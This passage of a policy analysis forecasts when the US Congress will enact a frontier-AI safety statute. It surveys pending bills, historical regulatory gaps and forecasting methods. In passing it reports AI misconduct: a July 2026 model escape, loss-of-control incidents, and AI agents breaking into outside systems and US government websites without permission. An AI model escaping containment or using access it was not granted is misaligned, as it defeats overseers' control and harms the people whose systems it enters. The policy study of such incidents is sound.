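The outside body would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours if it finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary of commerce could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for 90 days, renewable, on a final one. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. The bill also counts any loss of control as a reportable incident, even if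 no one is hurt, so it would cover more of this year's cases than SB 53 does.

Under the bill's unusual safety test, the outside body checks whether the developer has reduced risk far enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no agreed way to measure the benefits or the risk, so the result would depend heavily on who does the assessing. Unlike Ball's plan, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest companies to use such a body, and its summary doesn't mention any protection from lawsuits in return.

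The preemption also became narrower. It would stop states from adding requirements on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing or incident reporting, a restriction aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. States would keep their powers over child safety, privacy and consumer protection. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, this won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the draft.

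The July escape came in the week of the bill's introduction, so it cannot explain the bill's original text, though it may still lead to changes. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, wanted to add language on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Eleven other AI bills cleared committee over the summer and may have better prospects, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

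In October Anthropic circulated its own draft bill. The Commerce Department would need a federal court order to block a model, and could seek one only if a bioweapon, a cyberattack or an escaped model posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. The bill would also preempt SB 53. Safety advocates called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic said it would reconsider the thresholds and the preemption language. The organised-interest view predicts this, since a company is asking in advance for a rule that suits it. But Anthropic also wants to require outside evaluators to report dangers, which goes beyond current federal law.

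On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, a rival to the FRONTIER Act. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), it would require safety frameworks and incident reports and give the government emergency power to stop dangerous models. The main difference from the FRONTIER Act is that states could adopt stronger rules. Maloy is a Republican from Utah, so leaving room for state laws has some Republican support. The sponsors have not yet published a full bill.

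### The Senate, the president and the Speaker

In the Senate, majority leader John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, have been negotiating a separate bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their models to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block an unsafe model, the company could challenge the decision in court, and the bill would override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text by mid-September. That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills.

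The strongest opposition came from President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes Trump, who called the danger a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He added, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" Johnson thought the industry's warnings were overstated and said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." He feared that a moratorium would end the United States' lead over China.

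Trump's second remark is the simplest form of the general-law view, and Johnson's is the private-rules view. Neither explains why the Medicare breach went unreported for three months under existing law, or who would enforce a promise a company decides to drop.

Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, pointed to Trahan's work in September as an example of what the party is doing on AI. In October he declined to rule out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose one because it would take work away from them. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

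The bills now before Congress lapse on January 3, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster, including at least four from Republicans. Trump will still be president, and overriding a veto would take at least eleven Republican senators and, if every House member voted, about thirty House Republicans.

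## Whether the earlier cases are a guide to frontier AI, and what they predict

Four years after ChatGPT's release, Congress has passed no law on frontier AI. This is normal compared with the earlier cases, where the shortest gap lasted five years and the median was 19. If frontier AI followed the same pattern, the chance of a federal safety statute by the end of 2028 would be about 15 percent. But China, the European Union and California all acted on AI faster than any government did in the earlier cases, and several features of AI also suggest a quicker response, so a fairer estimate is about one in three.

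### RAND's four analogues

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study from the research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these cases mainly because influential people were already proposing to govern AI in similar ways. The table gives Vermeer's assessment of each, and its last row applies the same tests to frontier AI in late 2026.

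| Technology | Serious security or safety risks | Military and civilian uses | Hard for newcomers to enter | Physical things to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption products | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering in the 1970s | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Frontier AI | Yes | Yes | Yes, but easier a step behind the frontier | Chips, but not weights |

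Vermeer concluded that the best guide depends on how AI develops. If dangerous AI stays expensive and needs equipment that governments can track, nuclear controls offer lessons. If AI poses little risk, governments can mostly leave it to private bodies, as they did with the internet. If AI becomes cheap but stays dangerous, Vermeer recommends arrangements like those for genetic engineering, in which scientists and public bodies agreed on limits together, and warns against copying the encryption controls. Today's strongest models fit the first description, and older models that anyone can download are moving towards the third.

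Genetic engineering also shows when a voluntary pause works. In the 1970s researchers agreed to stop certain experiments until they understood the risks, and everyone complied. The group was small and agreed on the danger. Far fewer AI developers agreed on the danger in 2023, when an open letter asked them to pause, and even many of its signatories ignored the request. Vermeer thought an incident that made the danger obvious might change this.

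### The speed of progress

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. If this continues, the length will grow about 15-fold during the passage of a bill that takes 14 months (the median time from trigger to rule). Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* points out that governments had more time with older technologies. The spindle, for example, took almost 120 years to spread outside Europe.

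There are reasons to be careful with METR's numbers. A blogger's reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but that a systematic error in the human times could move the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Progress is also uneven. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

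The encryption rules had a milder version of this problem, because faster computers kept making the permitted keys too weak. Ball expects thresholds based on a model's size to go out of date too, because today's frontier model soon becomes an ordinary one that a small firm can build. Ball would regulate companies instead of models. The upper tiers of the FRONTIER Act partly do this, because they depend on a company's revenue and spending.

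Fast progress makes a gap more harmful. It does not make Congress work faster, but it probably shortens the wait for a trigger. In most of the earlier cases, years passed before anyone in power noticed a problem, whereas governments were discussing ChatGPT within months of its release. This is the best reason to think that the 19-year median is too long for AI.

### A few companies, and models that stay inside them

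Ball notes that only a small number of firms build frontier models, so the government could oversee them without first becoming much larger. In this respect, frontier AI looks easier to regulate than personal data, which thousands of businesses hold.

But a few rich companies can also organise easily, as Olson's argument predicts, and competition law is unlikely to weaken them soon. *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that in 2023 the Federal Trade Commission failed to stop Meta from buying a virtual reality company and Microsoft from buying the game publisher Activision Blizzard. The number of developers may not stay small either. Abiri's law article *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen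 months. A law that covers only the largest American companies would miss other developers that catch up with them.

Models that companies use only internally are harder to fit into the historical pattern. The earlier gaps begin when an ability leaves the laboratory, but an AI system that does research inside its developer may never leave, and it could still matter more than anything on sale. In November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research was probably responsible for most of the increase. Mowshowitz warns that a naive extrapolation would bring full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems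 improve their successors without human help, in less than a year, though he adds that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck.

The public cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR could publish its broad conclusions and say that Anthropic had made cuts.

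Secrecy is not new, however. Credit bureaus kept their files hidden until 1970. CSIS describes a government programme for sharing information about cyberattacks, which many companies joined but few used to share anything useful. Sharing has worked better in aviation. Airlines send incident reports to Mitre, a non-profit research organisation, which shares them without names so that companies do not expose themselves to rivals or regulators. CSIS concludes that AI companies' good intentions should not stop lawmakers from considering binding duties to share information about risks.

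### Harm that nobody can undo

Most of the harm in the earlier cases was financial or could be partly remedied in court. Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) published a letter in November warning that AI could have consequences "both profound and irreversible". If that is right, the crisis view is not reassuring. Congress could take 33 years and three acts to regulate steamboats because each disaster killed only the people on one boat, and it could try again. The historical record also contains only gaps that societies survived, so it cannot show how often waiting ends in catastrophe.

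Irreversible harm also changes the calculation in Rinehart's argument for waiting. If waiting to regulate a dangerous technology would do 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary rule, waiting is better only when the chance that the technology is dangerous is below about 1 percent.

This is a strong argument for acting early, but weak evidence that Congress will. Legislators have usually responded after the harm has happened, and nobody has reported a death from the AI incidents of 2026. Vermeer notes that the public feared nuclear weapons partly because it had seen Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that in 2024 the scenarios for catastrophic harm from AI were much less detailed. They have since become more concrete, now that companies have disclosed agents breaking into outside systems.

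### The state's own stake

In the encryption dispute, the NSA and the FBI wanted controls and industry opposed them, but with AI the president himself wants to move fast. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the Trump administration's focus on winning a race with China and removing rules that might slow the country down. Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and rejects it on its own terms, arguing that if rivals catch up within months, a country that drops its safeguards gives up lasting protection for a short lead. This argument is weaker if the leading companies' unreleased models are further ahead than their public ones, because the published comparisons would then miss much of the lead.

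Military interest in a technology does not always delay rules for it. The United States first used nuclear weapons in 1945, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put all fissionable material under a government commission. That gap was shorter than any in computing, partly because the government already owned the technology. The law was also meant to keep nuclear knowledge in the United States, but the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Vermeer thinks a monopoly on frontier AI could be just as unrealistic.

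The federal government might change its mind if AI threatened the state itself. The English Crown regulated printing quickly for that reason, and OpenAI's agents have already gained access to American government websites without permission. For now, though, the state's stake in AI is the best reason to expect a long gap. McQue (2026), in the NPR report *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expects the administration to strongly oppose regulation in the new Congress.

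### Public opinion

Judging by the midterm exit poll cited in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026), AI seems to have mattered more to voters than any of the earlier gaps did. However, the poll combined data centres with model safety, and voters who oppose a data centre in their town do not necessarily want safety tests for models.

Strong public feeling does not guarantee a law. CSIS cites a survey in which only 3 percent of social media users said they trusted the information they saw there, yet Congress has barely legislated on the subject because the parties disagree about what to do. Their views were similar in 2015, when 74 percent of Democrats and 72 percent of Republicans thought that technology companies had a positive effect on the country. After the 2016 election, Democrats wanted platforms to remove more harmful content, while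 Republicans wanted them to remove less. CSIS expects any attempt to regulate what AI systems say to end the parties' agreement on AI in the same way. The current safety bills largely avoid this, which improves their chances of passing.

### Are model weights like encryption code?

The encryption controls failed partly because software is easy to copy, and Vermeer warns against any policy that depends heavily on controlling the spread of software or weights. Weights are easy to copy too, but they are far bigger than the programs in that dispute. Bernstein's Snuffle took up fewer than four printed pages. A model with a trillion one-byte weights, printed at two characters per byte and 3,000 characters per page, would fill about 670 million pages, so nobody could publish it as a book the way MIT Press published PGP. Someone with access could still copy the file onto a few disks.

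The secrecy of model weights matters more than their size. By the time the government was investigating Zimmermann, PGP was already spreading over the internet. The companies with the strongest models keep the weights to themselves, so the law can require them to guard the weights, as the AI Act does. Once somebody steals or publishes the weights, the situation becomes much more like PGP's. Ball notes that anyone who has a model's weights can often strip out its safeguards with very little computing power. The largest models would still need costly chips that governments can track, whereas PGP ran on an ordinary computer. Vermeer thinks controlling chips may stop working if people can build dangerous models on general-purpose hardware.

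The legal comparison is also imperfect. Judge Fletcher argued that source code is speech because programmers write and read it to exchange ideas. A training process produces weights, and a person who looks at them sees only numbers. They are closer to object code, on which the judges in Bernstein's case took no position. But the Sixth Circuit's comparison of code to a musical score could extend to weights, which most people cannot read but researchers publish for others to study. Weights probably have weaker protection than source code, but a ban on publishing them could still fail as a prior restraint.

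Free speech is a smaller obstacle to most of what Congress is considering. A duty to test a model or report an accident does not stop anyone from publishing, but the power to block a release does, at least for developers that publish their weights. The Justice Department's old advice on export licences was to define the grounds for refusal precisely and defend each refusal promptly in court, and that still seems good. Anthropic's draft, which requires a court order, comes closer to following that advice than the FRONTIER Act does.

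### What exactly to forecast

Forecasts about "AI regulation" are hard to compare because people mean different things by it. The forecast here is about one event, which happens when Congress enacts a statute that meets three conditions:

- It applies explicitly to AI models or their developers.
- It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to reduce or disclose the risk of serious harm, for example by testing models, following a safety framework or reporting incidents.
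- A federal agency or court can punish a developer that does not comply.

The event happens on the day the president signs the statute or Congress overrides a veto, even if the duties begin later. *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*, a RAND Forecasting Initiative question about 2025, used a similar test. Executive orders, voluntary testing, state laws and a statute that only preempts state laws do not count, but a federal statute copying California's SB 53 would.

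The count starts with ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, so the gap is now four years old.

### Three estimates

The Kaplan-Meier estimate gives S(t), the share of gaps that last longer than t years. For a gap that has already lasted t years, the chance that it closes within h more years is

P = 1 − S(t + h) / S(t)

None of the thirteen earlier gaps closed in its first four years, and two had closed by year six. At that rate, the chance of a statute by December 2028 is 2 in 13, or 15 percent.

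The second method uses no historical cases. It assumes that there is nothing special about today, so that today is equally likely to fall at any point in the gap's whole life. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott made this kind of reasoning well known in 1993. If the gap will last T years in all, the fraction that has passed, t/T, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The gap stays open for at least h more years only if that fraction is no more than t/(t + h), so the probability of this is

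t / (t + h)

A gap that has lasted four years therefore has an even chance of lasting four more. The chance that it closes by December 2028 is 1 − 4/6, or 33 percent.

The third estimate applies the first formula to the times from trigger to rule and treats the escape of July 2026 as the trigger. About five months have passed since then. Of the eight earlier gaps with a trigger, one closed in less time than that, so S is now 0.88. By December 2028 S will be 0.38, so the estimated chance of a rule by then is 1 − 0.38/0.88, or 57 percent.

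| Method | Statute by December 2027 | By December 2028 | By December 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier cases, counted from first use | 8% | 15% | 23% |
| Simple rule, t/(t + h) | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| Earlier cases, counted from the trigger | 43% | 57% | 79% |

The first two methods give different results because computing gaps have rarely closed early. Under the simple rule, half of the gaps that reach a given age should close by the time they are twice as old. This works fairly well for the older gaps. Ten of the thirteen were still open after ten years, and five of those had closed by year twenty. Of the five that remained, two had closed by year forty. But only three of the thirteen closed between years four and eight, when the rule predicts six or seven. New computing abilities usually had few users and got little attention in their first years, which is not true of ChatGPT.

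The simple rule's other weakness is that its answer depends heavily on the starting date. If the count starts in July 2026 instead of November 2022, the rule gives an 83 percent chance of a statute by December 2028.

The trigger estimate is probably too high. People often call an event a trigger because a law followed it, and they forget the many events that led to nothing. If Congress does not act, later historians may not treat the July escape as a trigger. The laws that followed quickly were also narrow and had few determined opponents. The earlier cases most like a federal AI statute are American privacy law and software liability. Both would also have put broad duties on an organised industry, and both gaps are still open.

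A one-in-three chance by the end of 2028 is a reasonable compromise. The chance could be higher because members of both parties have already drafted bills, which an event could speed up. It could be lower because Trump can veto bills until January 20, 2029. By the end of 2030, with a different president and two more years of incidents, the chance is probably a little over half.

### What forecasters have said

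Published forecasts vary even more than these methods, mostly because the questions differ.

- Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025), a page on a forecasting site, gives a 35 percent chance of a federal law, regulation or executive order mandating safety checks before January 20, 2029.
- Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025) gives 10 percent for a formal federal veto over the deployment of frontier AI before 2028.
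- Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US*, a play-money market, gave 64 percent in December 2025 for a law before 2028 that could in principle stop a model's training or release.
- Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* gave 26 percent in May 2026 for a new federal safety requirement during 2026.
- Manifold's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* listed related markets that in February 2026 gave 82 percent for testing requirements on frontier models by 2028, but 49 percent for a licence to develop them.

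The 64 percent deserves little weight. Only a handful of people had traded in that market, and it put the chance of a law being in force higher before 2029 than before 2030, although any law that met the earlier deadline would also meet the later one. Weeks before January 1, 2026, it also put the chance of a law before that date at 34 percent. Around the same time, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, forecasters put the chance that a similar statute would pass by then at 1 percent, and none did.

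The 35 percent figure is the most useful because it covers almost the same period as the forecast for December 2028. It also counts regulations and executive orders, so the chance of a statute alone must have been lower. However, it predates the incidents of 2026 and the midterm elections, both of which made a statute more likely. These two differences roughly cancel out, and 35 percent is close to the compromise figure.

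### Does history give a base rate at all?

A base rate is the share of similar cases in which something happened. Some people would object that the thirteen gaps can't provide one for frontier AI, because they aren't a random sample, some of them influenced others, and no earlier technology did its own research. Ball adds that advanced AI may change government itself, and with it the kinds of rules that are possible. Vermeer quotes a warning that "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half".

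The historical estimate depends heavily on which cases are counted. None of the seven American gaps closed before year 17, so counting only those lowers the estimate for December 2028 to zero. But seven cases are far too few to show that something never happens. Laplace's rule of succession, a correction for small samples, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives (0 + 1)/(7 + 2), or 11 percent. Even if all thirteen gaps were a random sample, two early closings would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 45 percent.

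But forecasters who reject the historical cases still need a starting point, and they usually take one from their impression of recent news. In December 2025 that impression led a few traders to put the chance of a law within weeks at 34 percent. With even a weak base rate, forecasters at least have to explain why this case should be different. There are good reasons to go above 15 percent here, including the early laws in China, Europe and California, but reaching 80 percent takes much stronger ones. The objection is more persuasive about harm than about timing, because the time legislatures took to act on hacking is some evidence of how long Congress may take with AI, but almost no evidence of what AI will do in the meantime.

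### What the four views predict for 2027 and 2028

*Crises.* If crises close gaps, the statute will follow an accident or attack that people can easily picture, and it will cover roughly what that event involved. The 2026 incidents are a weak trigger because nobody died. In earlier cases, the median time from trigger to rule was between 14 and 26 months. At that pace, a response to the July escape would come between September 2027 and September 2028, and it would probably deal with containment and incident reporting.

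*General law.* On this view, product liability suits and consumer protection cases will produce a workable standard of care before Congress does. CSIS is doubtful. It quotes two legal scholars who had found no court ruling that a software engineer was professionally negligent for failing to write reasonably secure software. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian whom its software had not recognised as one, prosecutors charged the person behind the wheel and not the company. The courts will also help decide how much state law survives. State of AI, which publishes a yearly report on the field, is watching for the first lawsuits by the federal task force that Trump set up to challenge state AI laws, and names Colorado's and California's as possible targets.

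If private rules are enough, the accord of September 2026, the companies' safety frameworks and outside evaluators will provide most of the oversight of frontier AI, and the leading developers will keep their promises when it costs them money. METR's assessment of Anthropic is evidence for this, because an outside body got unusual access without a law requiring it, and against it, because the company decided what the public could see.

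*Organised interests.* This view predicts a statute that the largest developers can accept and that overrides stricter state laws. Requests for such a law have already begun. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a proposal for a federal framework in June, the same week Sam Altman met congressional leaders. Anthropic circulated its draft in October. *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reports a similar request in November from Chamber of Progress, a technology policy group.

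Some Democrats want more than that. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate's new majority, proposes requiring independent evaluation of leading AI companies and making them liable for the risks they create (Giella 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Senator Hickenlooper asked both candidates to consider a select committee on AI and a ban on recursive self-improvement.

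| View | What would support it in 2027–28 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Crises | A statute within two years of an incident, aimed at that kind of incident | A statute in a quiet year, or a deadly incident followed only by hearings |
| General law | Appeals courts agree on a duty of care for AI developers | Contradictory rulings, or settlements that leave no precedent |
| Private rules | A company keeps back a profitable model because an outside evaluator objects | Another company weakens a promise just before it would have to keep it |
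| Organised interests | A statute with preemption, close to a company's own draft | A statute with new liability that the leading developers all opposed |

These outcomes can overlap. Legislation closed ten of the eleven earlier gaps that have closed, which suggests that a statute is the most likely way to close this one. If Congress passes one, it will probably be an existing bill that gained enough support because of an incident, with some preemption of state law to win over the companies and Republican senators. Otherwise, the United States will probably handle frontier AI as it has handled privacy, with strong laws in a few states, weaker ones in others, and federal agencies using older powers.

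The earliest signs will come from Congress. If a reintroduced bill with enforceable duties has the support of at least four Republican senators by the summer, the one-in-three estimate should rise to about a half. If neither chamber has passed such a bill by the end of 2027, the estimate should fall below 20 percent, because the presidential campaign will take up most of 2028. A deadly incident at any point would change the estimate more than anything on Congress's calendar.
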